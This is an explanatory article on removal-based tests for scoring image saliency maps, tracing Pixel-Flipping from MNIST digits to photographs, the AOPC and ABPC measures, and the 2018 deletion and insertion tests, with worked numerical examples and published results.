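# Pixel-Flipping and XRAI: testing saliency maps by removing pixels, and ranking regions instead of pixels

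## What saliency maps are and how removal tests score them

A saliency map is an image-shaped array of numbers that marks which parts of a picture an image classifier relied on to classify it. Researchers also call it a heatmap, because they usually show it as colour laid over the photograph. Developers use these maps to debug a model, or to check whether it has learned a coincidence in its training pictures instead of the thing they wanted it to recognise.

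Pixel-Flipping is a way of scoring a saliency map. It removes pixels from the image in the order the map gives and tracks the classifier's output. XRAI is a way of producing a map by ranking whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, and Pixel-Flipping can score the maps it produces. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) also proposes a scoring method, the Performance Information Curve (PIC), which makes it easy to confuse XRAI with Pixel-Flipping.

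### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a list of numbers, one per class. A classifier for ImageNet, a photo collection that much of this literature uses for its experiments, returns 1,000 of them. The raw numbers, or logits, can take any value, and a higher logit means more evidence for the class. A last step called softmax usually turns them into something like probabilities. As *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) sets out, the normalised values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its softmax output is

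$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

The softmax denominator sums over all classes, so removing part of an image can change one class's output by changing only another class's logit. This affects removal tests that track a single class. For example, suppose a picture of a cat and a dog has invented logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for a third class. Softmax gives the cat 0.88. If covering the dog lowers its logit to 0 and leaves the cat's at 5, the cat's output rises to 0.99, although the evidence for the cat has not changed. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the same effect when objects are added: adding the cat to an empty image raises the "cat" output from near 0 to 1.0, and then adding the dog lowers it to 0.6. The literature uses "class score" for both logits and softmax outputs, so a reader has to check which of them a given test records.

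### What the numbers in a map mean

An attribution method is any procedure that gives every pixel or region a number for its contribution to the class score. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed that positive values should represent evidence that the class is present, that negative values should represent evidence against it, and that all the values should add up, at least approximately, to the classifier's output.

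Many methods provide weaker information. One is gradient sensitivity, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used to make saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. It takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a large value means that a small change to that pixel would move the score a lot. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) object that this identifies changes that would make a picture more or less like a car, but not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car now.

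Four other methods recur. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach and colleagues, passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, splitting each neuron's share among its inputs so that the total stays the same down to the pixels. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* notes that LRP starts from the output before any softmax step. Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often all black, to the real image. Grad-CAM uses the coarse feature maps inside a convolutional network. In the recipe in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), it weights each feature map by its average gradient, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. Occlusion, the most direct method, covers one patch, runs the classifier again and takes the fall in the score as that patch's value.

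### Why there is no answer key

When two of these methods disagree about the same photograph, there is no known correct map to compare them with. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) points out that an expert would already have to understand how the network decides in order to write down the correct explanation. People want maps because they lack that understanding. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tries to get around the problem by using synthetic pictures, so that researchers can delete single parts of an object and compare the model's outputs. They can't delete parts as cleanly from ordinary photographs.

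A saliency map can be scored by how well it fills a hand-drawn outline of the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues ran a localisation test of this sort alongside their own curves. Localisation is reasonable to measure, but it differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which a map reflects what the model used rather than what a person finds plausible.

In Samek and colleagues' example of a handwritten 3, a map that highlights the whole digit matches its outline perfectly but is useless as an explanation, because those pixels alone do not separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. Part of the evidence is the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. Background can also be evidence. If a classifier recognises huskies partly by the snow behind them, a map that marks the snow is correct. A random classifier should get a random map, so a crisp outline of the object would be an error.

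Results on medical images are similar. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared maps from several methods for a breast MRI classifier. On the malignant scan it displays, every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion. But these methods scored differently over the test set, when the researchers removed the highlighted patches and tracked the model's confidence. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.336 for Grad-CAM, 0.417 for a variant called HiResCAM, and 0.512 for patches removed in random order. The classifier was weak (57% accuracy over three classes) and this is a single task, so the ranking may not hold for other models or tasks. The comparison is still valid, because a map is supposed to be faithful to the model it explains, even if that model is inaccurate. A map can also be perfectly faithful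 and give a doctor no information about disease, if the model relies on a confounder in the scans.

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), who examined ten metrics for maps of remote-sensing images, therefore put faithfulness and localisation in separate categories. Readability is different from both. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues use the file size of the compressed heatmap as a rough measure of readability. For VGG-16, a standard image network, the average was 5,795 bytes for Integrated Gradients and 698 for occlusion. An Integrated Gradients map gives each pixel its own value, which is more detail than most people can take in, even if every value is correct.

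### The common form of a removal test

Removal tests are meant to measure faithfulness without knowing in advance which pixels mattered. They are based on the idea that if the top-ranked pixels determined the decision, removing them should lower the class score more than removing other pixels.

Samek and colleagues wrote the procedure down in general form in 2015. Sort the locations in the image by their values in the map, which gives a sequence $r_1, \dots, r_L$. Start from the untouched image $x^{(0)}$ and apply a function $g$ that wipes out the information at one location after another:

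$$x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right), \qquad k = 1, \dots, L$$

The test runs the classifier on every $x^{(k)}$ and plots its output against the amount removed. If the map is good, the output falls quickly when the most relevant locations are removed first (MoRF) and slowly when the least relevant are removed first (LeRF). Some tests instead start from an emptied or blurred image and restore the most important parts first, so a good map produces a fast rise. An area computed from the curve then summarizes it as one number.

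In an invented example, a classifier gives the right class a score of 0.9 on an image of four regions. Removing the regions one at a time in the order given by map A produces scores of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Map B's order produces 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Both curves start and end at the same values because both go from the full image to one with every region removed. With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.275 for A and 0.575 for B. A lower area is better, so A is the better map by this test. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop from the starting score, here 0.58 for A and 0.34 for B. A higher AOPC is better, so A again ranks first. Comparisons usually include a random order as well, since the score tends to fall as regions are removed in any order.

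The score depends only on the order of the locations, so two maps that rank them identically get the same score, however different they look. The ranking can also ignore an attribution's sign. *FRInGe* (2026) ranks each pixel by the largest absolute attribution across its three colour channels, so a pixel that is strong evidence against the class is removed as early as one that is strong evidence for it.

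### Five choices that separate the variants

Published tests follow this basic procedure but differ in the unit they remove, the order of removal, the replacement value, the horizontal axis and the output they measure.

A removal test can erase single pixels, but neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so erasing one may barely affect the classifier. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) therefore removes whole superpixels, which are groups of adjacent pixels. Tests on vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, often remove patches.

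The order of removal causes confusion, partly because papers name it differently. Blücher and colleagues write "most influential first" for MoRF, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) calls the two orders "positive" and "negative". *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first and calls the resulting area a deletion score, so higher is better. Most other papers compute a deletion score by removing the most important pixels first, so lower is better.

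Removal tests fill each removed pixel with a replacement value, because an ordinary image file cannot leave a pixel out. They use black, the mean colour, random noise, blur or inpainting. Blücher and colleagues removed superpixels in random order, without a saliency map, and measured how much each design choice shifted the class probability. The kind of replacement changed the area under the probability curve by 0.188 on average (measured as an interquartile range), compared with 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the shape of the segments.

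In the breast MRI study, whether the test could distinguish Grad-CAM from a random order depended largely on how patches were removed. When Poolpol and colleagues filled patches with black, the scores were nearly the same, 0.347 for Grad-CAM and 0.355 for a random order. When they switched the patches off inside the transformer, which required no fill, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. They suspect that the filled-in scans were out-of-distribution, too unlike the training data for the model's output to mean much. Their black was well below any intensity in the test scans, so a milder fill might distort the results less.

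Most tests put the share of the image removed on the horizontal axis, but they stop at different points, which can change which method wins. In the Pixel-Flipping runs of the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues, the curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the most steeply at first and then levelled off, so a test that ends after a few per cent of the pixels would score it too favourably. Kapishnikov and colleagues instead use the compressed file size of the partly restored image, as an estimate of how much information it contains.

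Removal tests usually track the softmax value of one class, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. *Learn to Rank* also tracks top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model still ranks the right class first. This measure ignores any loss of confidence too small to change the top class. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to a model that answers in text and so has no fixed list of classes. It records the log-likelihood of the model's own response, rescaled so that the blank image and the original image set the ends of the scale.

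| Test | Unit | Order | Replacement value | Horizontal axis | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues (2015) | 9 × 9 pixel windows | removes most relevant first | random values | windows removed, up to 100 (15.7% of the image) | class score |
| Kapishnikov and colleagues | pixels the map selects | restores most important first | blur | compressed size relative to the original | accuracy, or softmax relative to the original |
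| Poolpol and colleagues | patches | removes or restores most important first | black, white, image minimum, or patches switched off | share of patches, in 5% steps | confidence |
| *What Pixels Are Enough?* | pixels | removes least relevant first | mean of each colour channel | share removed, up to 90% | softmax of the target class |
| *FRInGe* | pixels | removes or restores most important first | blur | share of pixels replaced | softmax of the target class, normalised |

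Changing either the removal order or the way gaps are filled, two of the five choices, can move a method from first place to last. Blücher and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, LRP and gradient saliency. Integrated Gradients came first and gradient saliency last when they removed the most influential superpixels first and filled the gaps from random training images. Integrated Gradients came last when they reversed the removal order. It also came last when they kept the original order but filled the gaps with plausible content from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Blücher and colleagues observe that papers introducing a new attribution method tend to report a single set-up.

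## Pixel-Flipping: from handwritten digits to photographs, 2015 to 2017

Bach and colleagues devised Pixel-Flipping to check layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the attribution method they introduced in 2015. LRP's heatmaps looked sensible, but that was no evidence that the network used the highlighted pixels. They developed the test on MNIST, a collection of small scans of handwritten digits in which almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper. Removing a pixel from these scans means changing ink to paper or paper to ink, but there is no such obvious way to remove a pixel from a photograph.

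### Flipping handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues rescaled the 28 × 28 images so that white pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1. They flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. A mid-grey pixel has the value 0 on this scale and would not change, so the operation works only because MNIST contains few greys.

The scale of the pixel values also affects the map. LRP splits a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, and an input of 0 contributes nothing. Coding blank paper as 0 would therefore have given it no relevance, whatever the network had learned. The researchers coded it as −1 so that white pixels could count as evidence as well as black ones.

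Their network had three hidden layers of 1,296 units each and reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training iterations. During training, they shifted the digits by up to four pixels so that the network would learn shapes instead of positions. They also added 10% salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The noise probably made pixel flips less disruptive in the later test, because a digit with a few flipped pixels resembles the noisy training digits.

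Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the prediction for the true digit fall sharply, on average over the 1,011 threes and 983 fours that the paper counts in the test set. When the researchers instead flipped the pixels with scores closest to zero on the same digits, the prediction fell very slowly. So the LRP scores separated pixels that mattered to this network from pixels that hardly did. Averages over all ten digits showed the same pattern. With the highest scores first, the prediction for the true class fell until another class overtook it, and with the near-zero scores first it stayed high much longer. The researchers plotted a random order beside the near-zero one for comparison.

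To test negative scores, Bach and colleagues computed each map for a class the digit did not belong to, 8 for the threes and 9 for the fours. They then flipped the most negative pixels first, which removes the evidence against the wrong class. The prediction for the true class again fell sharply. At some intermediate amounts of flipping, the network classified the threes as eights. With the fours, flipping produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the prediction for 9 rose only moderately.

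They also followed single digits, flipping 1% of the pixels (about eight) at a time until the predicted class changed. Different examples of the same digit could end up in different classes, because the nearest alternative depends on the handwriting. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first removes evidence for one class without steering the digit towards any other. Flipping the negative pixels in a map for a wrong class steers the digit towards that class, and the altered digits they show from those runs look plausible to a person as the target digit.

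### Blank paper as evidence

In one run, Bach and colleagues flipped only blank pixels outside the digit, choosing those with the highest positive scores, and the prediction for the true class fell fast. In images of a 3, the highest-scoring blank pixels were those that turned the digit into an 8 when flipped. For a 4, the important blank area is the gap at the top, because closing it with a stroke would make a 9.

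This is why they chose not to score maps against an outline of the object. They expected the same problem in photographs, where bottles can be evidence for a dining table and sky can be evidence for an aeroplane. In their photograph of a tabby cat, LRP gave some relevance to the road surface under the cat, which is similar to the fur in colour and texture.

The digit results are good evidence that LRP's scores carry information about the network, but they don't show that the scores carry more than a gradient map would. Bach and colleagues compared LRP's order with near-zero and random orders, but not with the order from another attribution method. They also conceded a "mild bias" in favour of their method, since a network can learn digits well and probably relies on much the same strokes as a person does.

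Flipping also does not transfer directly to photographs. In their example, a grey box would hide a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur. They thought researchers might have to build a separate mask for each category of object. For photographs, they showed heatmaps from an ImageNet network and judged them by eye.

### From single pixels to patches of noise

Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs in a preprint later the same year. All five had also worked on the LRP paper. They overwrote small square patches with random colours and treated all patches alike, which was simpler than using a mask for every category.

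They began by reducing a heatmap to the ordered list of locations $r_1, \dots, r_L$ described in the previous section. MoRF (most relevant first) starts with the original image $x$ and removes locations in the order of this list, and $x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}$ is the image after $k$ removals. The MNIST flip is one choice of the removal function $g$, where each location is a single pixel and removing it means multiplying its value by −1.

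Removals accumulate because each step starts from the image produced by the previous one. The order of removal stays fixed because it comes from a saliency map of the original photograph. If a network can recognise a dog from either eye, the second eye may become much more important once the first is removed, but the order does not change to reflect that.

For $g$, they replaced all the pixels in a 9 × 9 window with values drawn from a uniform distribution. The windows did not overlap, and each covered 0.157% of the image. In the 2017 journal version, Samek and colleagues wrote that they chose this size because it let them change a substantial part of a photograph in 100 steps, the most they could feasibly compute. It also roughly matched the size of the convolution filters in the networks they tested.

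They chose uniform noise because they wanted to call a region highly relevant if overwriting it in *arbitrary* ways lowers the class score, so they avoided any replacement designed for a particular kind of content. In the journal version, they add that a model of realistic patches could introduce its own biases, and they consider it an advantage that noise tests the classifier on images unlike real ones. In an appendix to the preprint, however, they had written that an ideal replacement would not move the image far from realistic data. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and later objections about out-of-distribution images start from the same conflict.

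### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek and colleagues defined AOPC, the average drop in the class score, as

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f\left(x^{(0)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

Here $f$ is the class score, $k$ counts the removals and $L$ is now the total number of removals. Each bracket is the drop from the original score after $k$ removals. The angle brackets with the subscript $p(x)$ stand for the average over all images in the dataset. The sum has $L+1$ terms because it includes $k = 0$, where the drop is always zero because nothing has been removed yet.

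An image's original score is the same for every map, so ranking maps by AOPC amounts to ranking them by the average height of the curve. When the set-ups match, this is equivalent to ranking them by the 2018 deletion score.

The AOPC value depends on where the test stops. In the invented four-region example from the previous section, removing regions in the order of map A lowered the score by a total of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 after successive steps. AOPC is 0.58 over all four steps, 0.43 if the test stops after two, and 0.30 if it stops after one, although the map and the model are the same. Two AOPC values are comparable only if both tests removed the same amount in the same number of steps.

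AOPC is also in the units of $f$. If $f$ is a logit, an image whose score falls from 30 to 15 adds three times as much to the average as one whose score falls from 10 to 5, though both scores halve. A few images with large logits can therefore strongly affect the result.

### The comparison on three photo collections

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with gradient sensitivity and with deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus that sends a signal back from the network's output towards the pixels and discards negative values at each rectifying layer. They used two networks with the same architecture, both trained by other groups. One recognised ImageNet objects, and the other recognised scenes after training on about 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories of the MIT Places collection.

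They tested the ImageNet network on ImageNet photographs, and the scene network on both MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of scenes. They used 5,040 images from each of the three collections. For each order, they overwrote the first 100 patches, 15.7% of the image, and repeated the process ten times with fresh noise. This produced about five million altered images per order and dataset, and running two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. They computed every map for the class the network had predicted, so the test needed no correct labels.

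LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution came second and was clearly better than a random order. Sensitivity did worst, and on SUN397 its curve lay below the random one, meaning that overwriting the patches the gradient ranked highest lowered the score less than overwriting random patches.

The same scene network gave a different result on MIT Places, where sensitivity beat the random order, at least for the first patches. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places photographs, and the SUN397 photographs are less like those, so its local slopes on SUN397 may be unreliable. This is plausible, but they ran no separate experiment to check it, and the two collections may differ in other ways.

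Gradients can also be correct when sensitivity scores poorly, because a gradient describes the effect of small changes and the test makes large ones. The journal version illustrates this with a photograph of a scooter on a street. The gradient is large on the empty road because adding scooter-like shapes there would raise the score for "scooter". But the test measures only the evidence lost when pixels are overwritten with noise, and overwriting the road removes little evidence for a scooter.

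The gap between the best method and a random order was much larger on ImageNet than on the two scene collections. Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so even random patches contain some of it, while the background of an object photograph often matters less. In a side experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, they computed AOPC for one network at several stages of training and found that it correlated with the network's accuracy. They hoped to use heatmap quality to judge networks without labelled data. The same finding is a reason to compare the AOPC values of different maps only within one model and one dataset.

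They also used the compressed file size of the heatmaps to measure their complexity. On ImageNet, the average PNG file was 154 kilobytes for LRP, 164 for deconvolution and 177 for sensitivity, the same ranking as in the removal test. This agreement is suggestive at most, since a simple heatmap can still highlight the wrong places.

### Least relevant first, and the choice of replacement

The opposite order, least relevant first (LeRF), entered the literature in the appendix to the 2015 preprint. Samek and colleagues introduced it to compare ways of overwriting a patch. They kept the map fixed and asked which replacement destroyed the class when it hit relevant patches while leaving the class intact when it hit irrelevant ones. LeRF reads the same list from the back:

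$$x^{(0)}_{\text{LeRF}} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}_{\text{LeRF}}, r_{L+1-k}\right) \quad \text{for } 1 \le k \le L$$

At the first step, $k = 1$ and the index is $L$, the last and least relevant location. They expected the class score to stay near its original value for a long time and then to drop quickly towards the end. To measure the gap between the two orders, they defined the area between the perturbation curves (ABPC):

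$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{LeRF}}\right) - f\left(x^{(k)}_{\text{MoRF}}\right) \right) \right\rangle_{p(x)}$$

Suppose that, for map A, removal in reverse order gives scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, while removal in the original order gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The gaps are 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so ABPC, their average, is 0.36.

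With LRP maps on SUN397, they compared four replacements:

- *Uniform* draws each colour at random from the whole range.
- *Dirichlet* also draws at random, but from a distribution fitted to the colour statistics of photographs.
- *Constant* inserts the average colour that the dataset has at that position.
- *Blur* smooths the patch with a Gaussian filter.

Blur failed to remove the information, since the network's output stayed relatively high even with the most relevant patches blurred. The constant colour did not make the output fall abruptly either. Both kinds of noise gave much larger ABPC values. They also made the LeRF curve fall faster than blur or the constant colour did, which suggests that noise lowers the output somewhat even in patches with little to do with the class. Samek and colleagues accepted this because the MoRF curve fell faster still.

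ABPC has a drawback for this purpose, as they acknowledged, because its value depends on the quality of the map and the classifier as well as on the replacement. A replacement that looks poor with one attribution method might do better with another. The 2017 journal version omits the appendix, so it includes MoRF and AOPC but not LeRF.

Later researchers turned LeRF into a test of maps, which catches errors that a short MoRF run can miss. If a map ranks an important region low, a MoRF run that stops after 100 patches may never reach that region, while a LeRF run removes it early and the score drops too soon. Samek and colleagues stated that the order of the irrelevant regions was unimportant for the MoRF test.

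### Whether the test favours LRP

LRP ranked first on every dataset in a test designed by its own inventors, which invites suspicion. Samek and colleagues answered that the test and LRP rest on independent assumptions. LRP requires the total relevance to stay the same from layer to layer, whereas the test only assumes that a good map ranks locations by how much they matter to the classification.

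This part of the reply is sound. AOPC uses only the order of the locations, and a map can have the right total but a useless order, so conservation alone does not ensure a good ranking. Bach and colleagues had already given an example, a rule that conserves relevance perfectly but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so that all the inputs appear to support whatever the classifier decided.

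Samek and colleagues added that their set-up was, if anything, slightly unfair to LRP. LRP explains how far a score lies from zero, which it treats as the point of greatest uncertainty. That suits a classifier that gives a yes-or-no answer for one class. A network with many classes only has to give the correct one the highest score, so its point of greatest uncertainty is probably above zero. They nevertheless used the networks as other groups had trained them and took the LRP settings from the earlier paper without tuning them.

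Their reply doesn't cover the choices they made within the test. They had tried the four replacements only on LRP maps, where a replacement does well if it separates LRP's top patches from its bottom ones. Uniform noise was one of the two that did well, and they used it for the main comparison. This choice may or may not have helped LRP against the other methods. The reported experiments can't settle the question, because they compared the methods using only uniform noise.

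Samek and colleagues did examine patch size in the journal version, where they repeated the comparison with windows of 1 × 1, 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 19 × 19 pixels. A version of LRP came first each time. Of the other two methods, deconvolution beat sensitivity with the 9 × 9 and 19 × 19 windows but not with the smaller ones. They suggest that this is because deconvolution maps look like the network's filters. A window near the size of a filter, 11 pixels across in these networks, wipes out that filter's whole response, while a single pixel barely affects it. LRP maps often trace the outline of the object, and even small windows along an outline can destroy its shape.

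The total area overwritten may also contribute, because over 100 steps it grows with the window size. One hundred single pixels cover about 0.2% of the photograph, 3 × 3 windows 1.7%, 5 × 5 windows 5% and 19 × 19 windows 70%. The smallest windows therefore test only the top of each ranking, while the largest reach far down it. The experiment cannot separate the effect of window size from the effect of the total area removed.

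The results are fairly good evidence that LRP ranked locations better than the other two methods when uniform noise replaced the removed pixels. The order of the other two is less certain. Neither version of the paper includes Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM, so neither ranks the methods that later studies compare most often.

### How scores become a ranking

Pixel-Flipping needs one score per location, but a colour pixel has three channels and an attribution method may score each one separately. For LRP, Samek and colleagues added up the three channel scores and kept the sign. For sensitivity and deconvolution, they took a norm, either the square root of the sum of squares or the largest absolute value, so the combined scores were never negative.

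An example with three invented pixels shows how much this can matter. In this example, the channel scores are exact, so removing a pixel lowers the class score by the sum of its three channel scores.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Signed sum | Absolute value of the sum | Largest absolute channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5, −4, 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | +2, +2, +2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | −3, −3, −3 | −9 | 9 | 3 |

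Each rule puts a different pixel first. Suppose the class score starts at 20. Ordering by the signed sum removes the pixels in the order 2, 1, 3, which produces scores of 14, 13 and 22 and an AOPC of 2.75. Ordering by the absolute value of the sum gives the order 3, 2, 1, with scores of 29, 23 and 22 and an AOPC of −3.5. Ordering by the largest absolute channel gives the order 1, 3, 2, with scores of 19, 28 and 22 and an AOPC of −2.25. The attributions are perfect in all three cases, but the last two rules give a negative AOPC because they remove evidence against the class too early.

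Part of LRP's lead in the photograph experiments may therefore come from the signs of its scores. Samek and colleagues list the distinction between positive and negative evidence among the reasons for LRP's better result, but they did not measure its contribution by testing LRP without signs. Keeping the gradient's sign would not have made the comparison even, because that sign shows only which way to change a colour value to raise the class score.

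Signs also change what LeRF measures. A signed list ends with the strongest evidence against the class, so removing pixels from the back can raise the class score above its starting value before it falls. In the example, the LeRF curve would jump from 20 to 29 at the first step. The long flat stretch that Samek and colleagues expected appears if the list ends with pixels that score near zero, as it does after taking absolute values. Bach and colleagues had tested the two cases separately on MNIST. One run removed the pixels with scores nearest zero first, which is LeRF on absolute scores, although the name LeRF came later. Another run tested negative evidence.

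Ranking patches requires a rule for combining the scores of 81 pixels into one. Summing and averaging give the same order if all patches are the same size, but taking the maximum can give a different one. A patch with one pixel of relevance 10 and zeros elsewhere has a sum of 10, while a patch with 0.5 at every pixel has a sum of 40.5, so the second patch ranks higher by sum and the first ranks higher by maximum. With signed scores, strong evidence for and against the class can also cancel within a patch and leave it in the middle of the list.

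Grad-CAM keeps only the positive part of its map, which can leave large areas at exactly zero. Sorting software then orders these tied pixels by an arbitrary rule, such as their position in the image. This hardly affects the start of a MoRF run, but it can determine the whole early part of a LeRF run.

### The procedure as researchers now use it

In their later review of explanation methods, Samek and colleagues present Pixel-Flipping as a short general algorithm. It works like the 2015 version, except that it removes single pixels in order of signed relevance and continues to the end of the list. The curve can describe one image or an average over a dataset. The published algorithm records a score only after each removal, so computing AOPC also requires storing the original image's score. Removing one pixel at a time from a 224 × 224 photograph would take 50,176 runs of the model, so an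 implementation can remove pixels in batches, as the MNIST study did with its steps of 1%.

The algorithm does not specify what should replace the removed pixels. For their own curves in the review, Samek and colleagues switched from the uniform noise of 2015 to simple inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings, to avoid adding visual artefacts. LRP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all did much better than a random order on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, another standard network. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. Samek and colleagues attributed this to VGG-16's simpler structure and its ordinary pooling layers, through which relevance is easier to pass back.

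They also found a case where a steep curve is misleading. After the 10% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients were flipped, a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog had lost most of its class score, although the dog still looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues describe the altered picture as an adversarial example, an image whose visible content disagrees with the network's output. Integrated Gradients had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that made the picture a dog. The early part of the curve looks the same whether flipping the pixels hid the dog or only changed the network's output, so telling the two apart requires looking at the altered image.

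## Deletion and insertion, 2018

According to *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), deletion and insertion are the most popular tests of whether a saliency map is faithful. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced both tests along with an attribution method. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first, and the insertion test restores them first to a blurred copy of the image. A good map has a low deletion score, because the class probability falls quickly, and a high insertion score, because it rises quickly.

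Deletion is therefore Pixel-Flipping in most relevant first order (MoRF), summarised by the area under the curve. The RISE paper does not cite Bach and colleagues or Samek and colleagues, but *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats both scores as variations of Pixel-Flipping. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses the name "Deletion" for the 2015 test.

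### The two procedures

Both procedures take a classifier $f$ that returns the probability of the predicted class, an image $I$, a saliency map $S$ and a number $N$ of pixels to change per step. In slightly simplified notation, the procedure for deletion is:

```
h[0] = f(I);  n = 0
while I has non-zero pixels:
    set the next N pixels of I, in the order given by S, to 0
    n = n + 1
    h[n] = f(I)
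return the area under h[i] plotted against i/n, for i = 0, ..., n
```

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* that RISE sets pixels to zero after preprocessing, which subtracts an average colour from the image. A removed pixel therefore has that average colour, which is close to grey, rather than black.

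Insertion starts from a blurred copy $J$ and ends at the original:

```
J = blur(I)
h[0] = f(J);  n = 0
while J differs from I:
    copy the next N pixels, in the order given by S, from I into J
    n = n + 1
    h[n] = f(J)
return the area under h[i] plotted against i/n, for i = 0, ..., n
```

Petsiuk and colleagues write in their supplement that the first recorded value of the insertion curve is $f(I)$, the score of the original image. This is apparently a mistake, since the curve should start with the score of the blurred image. Code that followed it literally would raise every map's insertion score for a given image by the same small amount, without changing the maps' ranking.

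The step size determines how many times the classifier must run. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses 224 steps of 224 pixels, which covers all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image and takes 225 runs per curve. Brunke and colleagues change one pixel at a time, which takes more than 50,000 runs. According to the documentation of the explanation library from deel-ai, a French research project, the number of steps and the share of the image changed can both alter the score drastically.

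### Why deletion uses a constant and insertion a blur

Petsiuk and colleagues chose the replacement pixels for each test separately because they were worried about a different failure in each. Restoring pixels to a plain grey canvas creates sharp edges that were not in the photograph. If the first restored region is oval, the classifier may classify it as a balloon with high confidence. A blurred canvas avoids these sharp edges, so they use blur for insertion. The Performance Information Curves published with XRAI also start from a blurred image.

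Blur works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse information that remains. Samek and colleagues had found the same weakness when they blurred patches in 2015. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, and a constant colour does that better.

That aim is questionable, since a classifier can lose confidence in an image that still plainly shows the object, as it did with the mountain dog in the Integrated Gradients example. They also justify blur by noting that a blurred canvas gives higher insertion scores for all methods, but raising every map's score does not make the test more accurate.

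Part of the increase may come from the blurred image itself. Brunke and colleagues report that the blur used in RISE, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, can leave the probability of the target class well above zero. The curve then starts high before the test has restored any pixels. They used a standard deviation of 10 pixels instead, which brought the starting probability close to zero. *Poly-CAM* combines a standard deviation of 5 with a window of only 11 × 11 pixels. That window cuts the Gaussian off one standard deviation from its centre, so it blurs less than the full filter would.

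### The ImageNet results

RISE runs the classifier on thousands of copies of the image, each dimmed by a different smooth random mask. It then scores each pixel by the average class probability over those copies, weighted by how much of the pixel each mask left visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM, LIME and sliding-window occlusion with a 64 × 64 patch on the ImageNet validation images. LIME hides random sets of superpixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses.

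| Method | ResNet50 deletion | VGG16 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns, with RISE first. Its narrowest lead is 0.0034, over LIME on VGG16 deletion, where RISE's score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs. Its leads on insertion are much larger. The table has no row for a random order, so it does not show how much better than chance any method is.

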